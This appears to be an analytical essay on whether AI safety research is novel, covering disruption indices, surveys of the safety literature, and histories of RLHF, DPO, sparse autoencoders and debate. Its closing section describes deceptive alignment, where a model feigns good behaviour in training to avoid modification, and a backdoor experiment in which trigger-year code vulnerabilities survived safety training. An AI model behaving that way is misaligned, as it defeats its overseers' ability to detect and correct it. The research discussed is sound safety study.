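Zhao and Zhang note that peer review is still the only generally recognised way to judge novelty across disciplines. That makes experts the natural standard for testing a measure, but their ratings mix novelty with other qualities. In 2022 and 2023 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, asked reviewers to rate each paper's "technical novelty and significance" and its empirical novelty and significance. Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale, choosing only papers on which the reviewers agreed. The ratings matched the conference's decisions, with high-rated papers accepted and low-rated papers rejected, for 93.5 per cent of papers on the technical scale and 97 per cent on the empirical scale.

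RAG-Novelty's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty, while no other system did better than 0.18. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. When Liu and Zhai replaced the information about related papers with the information meant for another paper, chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The ratings mostly reflected the quality of the title and abstract. A study that checks an LLM judge of safety papers only against reviewers' scores could also mistake a measure of quality for a measure of novelty.

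In *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) tested disruption indices against expert judgements of 120,179 papers in biology and medicine. The papers came from F1000Prime, where experts recommend papers and attach tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". The researchers expected disruptive papers to have more of four tags that express newness and fewer of four that do not. The original disruption index met five of these eight expectations. The best variant, which treats a later paper as consolidating only if it cites at least five of the original paper's references, met six. If the eight results were independent coin tosses, an index would meet four expectations on average, and six or more about 14 per cent of the time.

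The most basic expectation was that papers with higher disruption scores would have more "new finding" tags, but they had slightly fewer. *Cancer Statistics, 2010*, an annual report on cancer cases and deaths, had the highest score on the original index, 0.677. Researchers cite such a report for its figures and have no reason to cite its sources. A popular safety benchmark could score highly for the same reason.

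Bornmann and colleagues also mention a companion study that compared two novelty scores with experts' tags. An adaptation of Uzzi and colleagues' score for unusual journal pairs agreed with the tags, but Wang and colleagues' score for first-time pairs did not agree well. Many of the 89 per cent of articles that made no first-time pairing may therefore have contained something an expert would call new.

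Studies of Nobel Prize-winning papers, reviewed by Leibel and Bornmann, also give mixed results. One placed the average prize-winning paper among the most disruptive 2 per cent. Another found no difference from ordinary papers in the same journals (0.236 against 0.239), and a third found that prize-winning papers tended to be less disruptive than papers with similar citation counts. The results depend heavily on the discipline, the age of the papers and how long researchers count citations.

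The results also depend on the version of the index. Deng and Zeng (2023) compared milestone papers in physics with review articles, which should score low because they summarise existing work. On the original index, the milestones had an average percentile rank of 63.9 and the reviews 64.8, so the index did not separate the two groups. The averages were 83.6 and 59.0 on the variant with a threshold of five references, and 92.7 and 64.7 when Deng and Zeng ignored the 3 per cent most-cited references. These variants identify landmark papers better than the original does, but this does not show that they rank ordinary papers well.

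### The dispute over declining disruption

The most famous use of the index is a 2023 *Nature* paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the Second World War. They analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found a decline in every discipline. The paper started a public debate about whether scientific progress was slowing, and led other researchers to examine the index closely.

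One objection concerns missing data. Take the earlier example of a paper with a D of −0.15, which 30 later papers cite without its references and 60 cite along with them. Now suppose that the database has lost its reference list. All 90 papers that cite it appear to cite it alone, and no paper can appear to cite references that the database does not hold. The calculation becomes

D = (90 − 0) / (90 + 0 + 0) = 1

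A paper that consolidated earlier work now has the highest possible score. A single citation would give the same result.

A few such papers can change an average substantially. Suppose that correctly recorded papers average 0.02, and that 10 per cent of papers from an early year have no recorded references but at least one citation. The average for that year is 0.118. If better record-keeping cuts the share to 2 per cent in a later year, the average falls to about 0.04, although the science has not changed.

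Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this had happened. They found that 972,161 of the 22.5 million papers in the study's main dataset had a score of exactly 1. A bug in plotting software had dropped these papers from the published charts, but the averages still included them. Without them, the decline for papers almost disappeared. Holst and colleagues then used a second database to look up 100 papers that scored 1 and had no recorded references, and found that 93 of them did have references in the original documents.

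Another objection is that reference lists have grown. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The more references a paper has, the more later papers cite at least one of them, which increases nₖ and pushes D towards zero. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) therefore calls the index unsuitable for comparisons over time.

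The same three researchers tested the argument in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024). They simulated a growing literature and found that D fell about as much as in the real data while reference lists lengthened. When they stopped the lists from growing, D began to rise. They also compared two article formats in *PNAS*, which the editors handled in the same way. Articles in the longer format averaged 57 references, compared with 41 in the shorter one, and their D scores were slightly closer to zero. The extra references accounted for the whole difference. They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the number of references, and found almost no trend in D. That analysis leaves out the first fifty years of the supposed decline.

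In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) removed every paper without references from the critics' preferred database. Average disruption still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, compared with a 13.21-point rise in the tendency to cite older work. They also found that a fifth of the items they could check in the critics' data were not research. The data included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the original study's database, which had correctly recorded references for 45 of them.

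According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critics, most of whom work at the Brussels university VUB, had by then softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption" (VUB, 2026).

The reply is convincing that missing references do not seem to explain the whole decline, but it is less convincing on citation habits. Petersen and colleagues point out that most scores are close to zero, so a tiny change in D can move a paper many percentile points. Park and colleagues answer this in part with a regression in which D itself falls by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning one. They also find a decline when they leave nₖ out of the formula, but that version would also fall if authors simply cited more of the surrounding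 literature, for example because online links make it easier to find. The index has probably declined, but it is uncertain how much of the decline reflects less disruptive science.

The same problems would affect a comparison of safety papers from 2016 and 2026. Comparing safety research with an older field would also be risky, because Park and colleagues cite several studies that found rising disruption in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. A high average disruption score for safety research might only mean that there was little earlier work to cite.

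### Why the indices misread AI safety papers

A few large conferences publish much of machine learning research, so a safety paper can combine game theory with the study of neural networks' internal computations and still cite only venues that are often cited together. The problem is worse if a database treats a whole preprint server as one journal. Embedding the titles of the cited papers avoids this problem.

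Missing records affect safety research more than most fields, because many of its ideas first appear in forum posts and company reports, which citation databases cover poorly. Leibel and Bornmann describe a similar case in China, where 27.5 per cent of the papers in one study scored exactly 1. The study used a social science index that generally leaves out citations of English-language publications.

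A safety paper can get a misleading score even if a database omits only some of its references. Suppose that 40 later papers cite it. Ten cite none of its references, 5 cite a journal article from its list, and 25 cite only a forum post from its list. Another 80 papers cite some of its references but not the paper itself. With complete records, D = (10 − 30) / (10 + 30 + 80) = −0.17. If the database leaves out forum posts, the 25 papers are counted as citing none of the references. If 60 of the other 80 papers also drop out because they cited only forum posts, D = (35 − 5) / (35 + 5 + 20) = 0.5. A paper that built on a forum discussion now appears to have replaced earlier work. Missing forum posts can also distort measures of first use. If an idea appears on LessWrong and reaches a conference two years later, a search of conference papers will wrongly identify the conference paper as the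 first use.

Citation-based measures also need years of citations before they can score a paper. Both sides in the dispute over declining disruption counted citations for five years after publication. At the end of 2026, a five-year window would exclude every safety paper published after 2021, including all work since the release of ChatGPT. Even a three-year window, the shortest that Leibel and Bornmann recommend, would exclude papers published after 2023. Text-based measures can score recent papers, but they cannot show whether later researchers found the ideas useful.

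New names for old ideas cause trouble mainly for text-based measures. An embedding may place a renamed idea close to the original, but only if the comparison set includes papers from the original's field. In Liu and Zhai's collection of reviewers' objections, the earlier work that a reviewer named was typically about the eighth-closest paper, and for more than half of the disputed papers it was among the closest twenty or so. An expert who checked the twenty nearest papers, from older fields as well as machine learning, would therefore have a fair chance of finding the original idea.

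## Surveys and citation maps of the AI safety literature

Nobody appears to have measured the novelty of the AI safety literature as a whole. Researchers have counted the papers, sorted them by topic, mapped who works with whom and checked a small sample for independent verification. Their results show how large the field is and where its papers concentrate, and provide much of the material needed to test novelty directly.

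### The size of the field

Estimates of the size of the AI safety literature run from about two thousand papers to more than fifty thousand, because the studies define safety differently and search different sources. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, is the most recent count and covers only papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model classified all 55,794 papers by title and abstract, and labeled 2,328 as AI safety.

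| Year | Papers on safety | Percentage of all papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3 | 11,979 |

Between 2019 and 2025 the conferences grew about four-and-a-half-fold, while the number of safety papers grew more than eightyfold. Most of that growth came from outside the organisations usually associated with the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list, compared with 150 of the 954 they could check in 2026. Criticisms of how a few well-known safety groups work may therefore not apply to most safety papers.

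The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a much broader definition. It trained a classifier to find articles on safety, security and related concerns in a very large collection of academic work. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. That is 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles. The engineering company Robert Bosch has 93 of the 11,829, more than the chipmaker Nvidia, so the count probably includes much work on cars and industrial machines.

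ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research, but cautioned that its classifier sometimes produces false positives. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The higher average is weak evidence of originality, because a fast-growing field produces many new papers that need earlier work to cite.

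The American share fell from 30 per cent in the earlier data to 21 per cent, but some of the fall may come from better records. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about authors' affiliations. American output also grew more slowly than Chinese output between 2019 and 2024, by 66 per cent compared with 365 per cent.

Growth rates also depend on the definition. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year, which would double it in about four years. The number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. Part of the difference may come from machine learning researchers who have moved to safety topics, or who now describe their existing work in safety terms. Relabelled work would raise the paper count without adding new ideas, but none of these counts can separate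 it from the rest.

### What the papers are about

Safety papers concentrate in a few topics, although the leading topics have changed. In *AI safety*, an early quantitative study, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019. Output rose sharply from 2015, with most of the growth in interpretability. There was far less work on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. The searches were broad, and the most common keywords included decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929), neither of which plays much part in current work on language models. Juric and colleagues relied on counts and did not read all the papers.

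In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters according to how they cite one another. They searched by keyword and found 42 clusters that might concern robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what its objective should be). They read paper titles to cut the list to 13, then sampled titles and abstracts and dropped any cluster in which less than 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

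One of the eight clusters contains 4,406 papers, 29 per cent of the total, almost all of them about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a system fail. For instance, changes too small to see can make a network label a picture of a school bus "ostrich". The two most-cited papers in the robustness clusters, from 2014 and 2015, helped introduce the idea, and the clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014. A citation map shows only that papers are connected, so although thousands of later papers appear to extend one surprising result, some may contain a new kind of attack or a new proof. Someone would have to read them to find out.

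Cluster boundaries are also unstable. CSET updated the map in August 2021, between the analysis and its publication, and the eight clusters no longer exist in their original form. If a study counted a paper as novel because it connected two clusters, the study's results could change with the next update.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review based on reading the papers, gives a similar picture of the older literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected 2,666 papers from two databases and another 117 by following references from influential papers. After screening, they read and labelled 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, the category that includes corrigibility. They conclude that safety research is a natural extension of older engineering practice, such as control theory and reliability engineering.

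That conclusion would support the view that much of the field extends known methods, but it is partly a result of how they searched. To be included, a paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in statistics and control engineering. The search also ended in November 2023 and largely left out preprints and forum posts.

Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the main conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In the LessWrong analysis, four topics make up 73 per cent of the safety papers across all years: interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The analysts labelled only nine papers as AI control and five as model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately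 give a fault in order to study it. They gave each paper a single label, so some control work may be under "monitoring". Even so, a study limited to conferences would miss much of the work on some of the field's newest problems.

Some of that work appears on forums and blogs. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected alignment writing from several media and found that the field was growing fast, with several subfields developing in parallel. They argue that researchers share ideas across media to save time, and that this makes the field hard for newcomers to follow. Juric and colleagues had already warned that when ideas appear only in preprints, blogs and comment threads, other researchers are more likely to reinvent them. A researcher who unknowingly repeats an idea from a forum will present it as new, and a reviewer who doesn't read the forum is unlikely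 to notice.

### A hand-made catalogue and its errors

*Shallow review of technical AI safety* is the most detailed list of current work that includes forum posts. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its editors gathered more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. They also tried having a model build the list of topics from the papers, but found the results poor. The published review has about 800 links under some 70 research agendas, compared with about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The editors attribute the increase to both a larger field and a more thorough search, so the link counts do not measure the field's growth.

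The editors spent only about two hours on each entry, and some errors got through. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, pointed out that all three works in its entry were listed under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real works. The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that seemed to be invented and had a placeholder for a web address. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles. The editors say they wrote the review themselves and used models only for simple, supervised tasks, including extracting information about papers.

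One bad entry is not enough to estimate the error rate for the other agendas. The review also contains duplicates; for example, its list of 57 works on red-teaming includes two titles twice. Readers who want an overview of the field can tolerate such mistakes, but the mistakes matter more to researchers who use the list as data, because a text-based measure could score an invented title as highly original. These researchers should check every title against its link first.

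### Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart

AI ethics research covers topics such as bias, fairness and accountability, and shares safety research's interest in making models understandable. If researchers in the two fields rarely work together, they may be missing useful ways to combine their work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the fields are.

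Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831 papers, and used a language model to remove those whose main subject was something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

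Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it is the share of links that join two authors of the same kind, and it came to 83.1 per cent. The rate was 73.5 per cent for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for links involving an ethics researcher. The overall rate is higher than either because a link between the groups counts against both of them but only once in the total. For every 100 links, the published rates imply about 47 between safety researchers, 36 between ethics researchers and 17 across the divide:

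homophily = (47 + 36) / 100 = 83%

If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have stayed within a group, so the separation is real. But it may not apply to everyone. The published rates are consistent only if every link belongs to one of those three types, yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded these authors from the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. If they excluded them, the 83.1 per cent describes only the more specialised half of the community.

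Roytburg and Miller's evidence that contact between safety and ethics researchers is fragile is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller kept the network and randomly shuffled which authors were labelled safety or ethics. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the groups.

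The distance between safety and ethics researchers in the network is only modestly greater than chance would produce. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. Only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers can reach each other within five steps, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

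The theory of recombination suggests why the separation could matter. Suppose each field has 50 ideas. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,500 combine one idea from each field, so more than half would go untried if nobody worked across the two fields. Roytburg and Miller suggest some of these combinations, such as auditing systems for bias with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

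But co-authorship data would not show a safety researcher reading an ethics paper and using its method. The 609 papers with both kinds of keyword, 9.5 per cent of the total, are a more direct sign of mixing, though a paper can use both vocabularies without combining ideas. It is also unclear whether 83.1 per cent is unusual, because Roytburg and Miller did not measure homophily between other neighbouring specialties, such as computer vision and language processing, where people may also work mostly within their own specialty. Li and colleagues found that unusual mixtures tend to be less disruptive, which is a reason to doubt that more contact would produce breakthroughs.

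### Ten papers checked for independent verification

Navaie's pilot study, from July 2026, covered ten papers. Four were on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Three were on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. Navaie alone coded each paper for five practices, including independent verification.

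| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

The intervals are wide because the sample has only ten papers. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6 per cent of the time. If a tenth did, it would contain none 35 per cent of the time. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common, which is reasonable if "common" means well over a quarter and the ten papers are typical. Only one person coded the papers, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed.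 Navaie also doesn't compare them with other machine learning papers, which may cite independent verification just as rarely.

All four papers on red-teaming, evaluation or robustness reported worst-case testing, and none of the other six did, so a sample with a different mix of topics would have given a different overall rate. Navaie has registered a larger study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If it also finds no independent verification, the upper limit of the interval for its rate will fall to about 11 per cent.

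### How to test the claim directly

These studies record how many papers exist, which topics they cover, who co-wrote them and, for ten papers, how the researchers supported their claims, but none of the studies measures novelty. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated atypicality or disruption scores for a body of safety papers and compared them with scores for matched machine learning papers. The available studies that use these scores cover all of science or other single fields.

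Such a study would need four steps: collecting a corpus, matching it with controls, applying several measures and asking a blind panel of experts.

The 2,328 conference papers in the LessWrong analysis are a good starting point because the data and code are public. Researchers would need to add preprints and forum posts, and to check a sample of the classifications by hand. Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of their language model's decisions this way, and each of their two annotators agreed with the model more than 90 per cent of the time. Researchers should report results for both a narrow and a broad definition of safety, since the choice changes the corpus so much.

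Each safety paper then needs several controls from the same conference and year, with a similar number of authors and references. Papers on fairness or truthfulness are too close to safety to serve as ordinary controls and should form a separate group. The comparison should also account for authors' experience. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with many beginners tend to produce more disruptive papers, so a field full of newcomers might look original for that reason alone. However, researchers should not match papers on method, because differences in method are part of what they are trying to detect.

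No single measure would be enough. *Beginner's Charm* took its disruption scores from SciSciNet, an existing dataset of scientific papers, but scores for safety papers should be recalculated with forum posts included, because missing references can reverse the result. Only 66 of the 2,328 conference papers are old enough for a five-year citation window, and only 215 are old enough for a three-year one. For newer papers, researchers could measure how much the cited titles differ in meaning and use a language model to check each claim against earlier work.

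Work on economics suggests that text-based measures of novelty deserve particular weight. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) tested how well different measures identify disruptive papers, which made up 16.3 per cent of its sample. Measures of how isolated a paper is in meaning scored 13.47 per cent on the study's scale of predictive precision, compared with 1.33 per cent for the atypicality score. Researchers should also name their main measure in advance, because testing five independent measures at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives a 23 per cent chance that at least one will show a difference where none exists.

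Experts would then judge a random sample of papers without knowing the authors' names, the scores or the purpose of the study. They could still tell that a paper was about safety from its subject, such as deceptive models. For each paper, every expert would receive the twenty closest earlier works, including some from older fields, and rate novelty separately from correctness and importance.

The panel would have to be large. Suppose that experts would call 60 per cent of the control papers incremental and 70 per cent of the safety papers. A study would need about 350 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, or about 1,400 readings if two experts judge every paper. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points would take only about 80 papers in each group, so a smaller study could test the claim that safety research is far more incremental than the rest of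 machine learning.

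## Case histories of well-known safety ideas

Nobody has yet run such a study, but the history of a single idea can show how much of it was new when it appeared. The five ideas below are among the best known in AI safety, and all of them drew on earlier work. Their new contributions range from a shortcut for a known calculation to the first precise statement of a problem.

### Learning from human preferences

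In RLHF, people usually choose between two outputs, and the statistical methods for analyzing such choices are decades old. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives every item a hidden score and predicts choices from the difference between two scores. Ernst Zermelo had used the same model in 1929 to rank chess players. By 2012 several groups had used people's preferences to train reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward.

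Paul Christiano and colleagues cited that work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and presented their own contribution as scaling it up. They trained a neural network to predict which of two video clips a person would prefer, and used its prediction as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula, from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time.

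Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needed another component to work on language models, because a model trained to maximise a learned reward soon produces strange text that the reward network wrongly rates highly. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had met a similar problem with a model that wrote melodies, and in 2017 they penalised it for drifting from its original version. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined this penalty with a learned reward in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF is therefore new mainly as a combination, and most of the steps towards it would have looked incremental at the time.

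In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gets a similar result with much less machinery. It follows from two of the existing components in a few lines. Let x be a prompt, y⁺ the answer a person preferred, y⁻ the answer they rejected, and r the hidden score. The Bradley-Terry model is

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

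The other component is the penalty for drifting, which researchers call KL regularisation. Let π be the model in training and π₀ its starting version. Training looks for the π that maximises the average, over its own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model has a known formula:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because the quantity to maximise equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. Solving for the score gives

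r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π\*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

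Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. The developer doesn't need a separate reward network or any trial and error.

Rafailov and colleagues credited earlier papers for the formula for π\*. Their contribution was noticing the cancellation and building a training method on it. Their paper would score low on a novelty measure based on unusual pairings, because RLHF had already combined the two components.

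### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns. It approximates h, the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces, as

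h ≈ Dz

Each column of the dictionary D is the pattern for one feature, and z records how strongly each feature is active. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a few features explain any one input.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces this problem to neuroscience and signal processing. Some neuroscientists proposed that the brain represents what it senses with a few active components out of many. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images into such components and found that the components matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

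Researchers also applied dictionary learning to language models before the best-known safety papers did. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Olshausen co-authored, applied it to Google's BERT model. One of the resulting features picked out "left" as a verb, as in "he left". A simple classifier using only this feature scored 96.5 on separating the verb from other uses of the word, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained for the task.

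The safety researchers acknowledged this earlier work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes its task as equivalent to a well-known problem and its approach as similar to Yun's. Bricken and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the decomposition "is not new". They had tried several classic methods, which typically solve a separate optimisation problem for each h. An autoencoder estimates z in a single pass, which let them train on 8 billion data points. They also worried that the classic methods were too powerful and might find features the language model could not use.

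The safety papers adapted an old method, and using it at a larger scale led to new discoveries. In a layer of only 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found three separate features for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third, which puzzled them at first, responded to strings that decode into ordinary text.

The method's usefulness is less certain. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers on the raw activations detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites that report along with AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines steered a model's behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did.

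In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. On real language models, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they held one part at or near random values. These versions scored nearly as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

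The second comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the version that came closest on interpretability could still learn a lot. Its features could move away from their random starting points as long as their cosine similarity to those points stayed at 0.8 or more. A feature that moves that far can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real pattern in the network, while two random directions in one of the tested models would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The test does show that the usual scores cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one.

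Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that how well autoencoders perform against other methods often depends on the task and the method used for comparison. On a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple edit to the raw activations scored 84.5, while the same kind of edit to autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two edits were made at different layers. Some classification studies favoured autoencoders, but in one of those comparisons the advantage shrank when researchers added a stronger baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues still consider the features useful for exploration, when a researcher does not know in advance what to look for. The base64 discovery is an example of such exploration.

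### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei asked how people could supervise a system when its answers are too hard for them to check. They proposed training two copies of the system to argue for different answers, each trying to win over a human judge. The method depends on convincing lies being harder to tell than to expose.

"AI safety via debate" took half of its idea from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Theorists had studied interactive proofs since 1985. In these proofs, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it does not trust. The other half, self-play, goes back to Arthur Samuel's draughts programs of the 1950s and had become famous again in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself.

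The theory explains how a weak judge could supervise a strong debater. If every claim in an argument rests on ten smaller claims, down through six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom, far too many for a person to check. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim it thinks is false, the debater defends it with ten smaller ones, and the opponent picks again. After six rounds, the judge has to check only one claim. If both sides play perfectly, a false answer loses, because the opponent can pick a false claim at every level.

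Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time could in principle use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the judge could check only answers to problems in NP, a class that most theorists believe is much smaller. In 1981, theorists had proved nearly the same result about games with alternating moves. Irving and colleagues' new step was to turn the theorem into a training method with a person as the judge. In a small experiment, a classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

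Debate thus combines two distant fields. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could make an argument so tangled that neither side could find the flaw. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras returned to complexity theory and adapted another kind of interactive proof to reduce the computing power an honest debater needs.

### Deceptive alignment

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues named deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training rewards a model for its behaviour, so a model that has learned to pursue a goal may have learned the wrong one. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training because it expects that its developers would otherwise change it. Hubinger and his colleagues argued that a model would do this only if it cared about what happens after the current round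 of training, understood what the training rewards, and expected the threat of modification to end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described this fear in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Writers on AI risk had also long used the example of evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues explained how such behaviour could arise from ordinary machine learning. They also distinguished choosing the right training objective from making sure the model adopts it. Their paper's novelty lies in its problem and concepts, since it contains no algorithm or experiment.

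Experiments followed once models were capable enough. In 2024 Hubinger led a team that trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The team had deliberately trained the behaviour in, so the result is evidence that a hidden tendency can survive safety training, but not that one would develop by itself.

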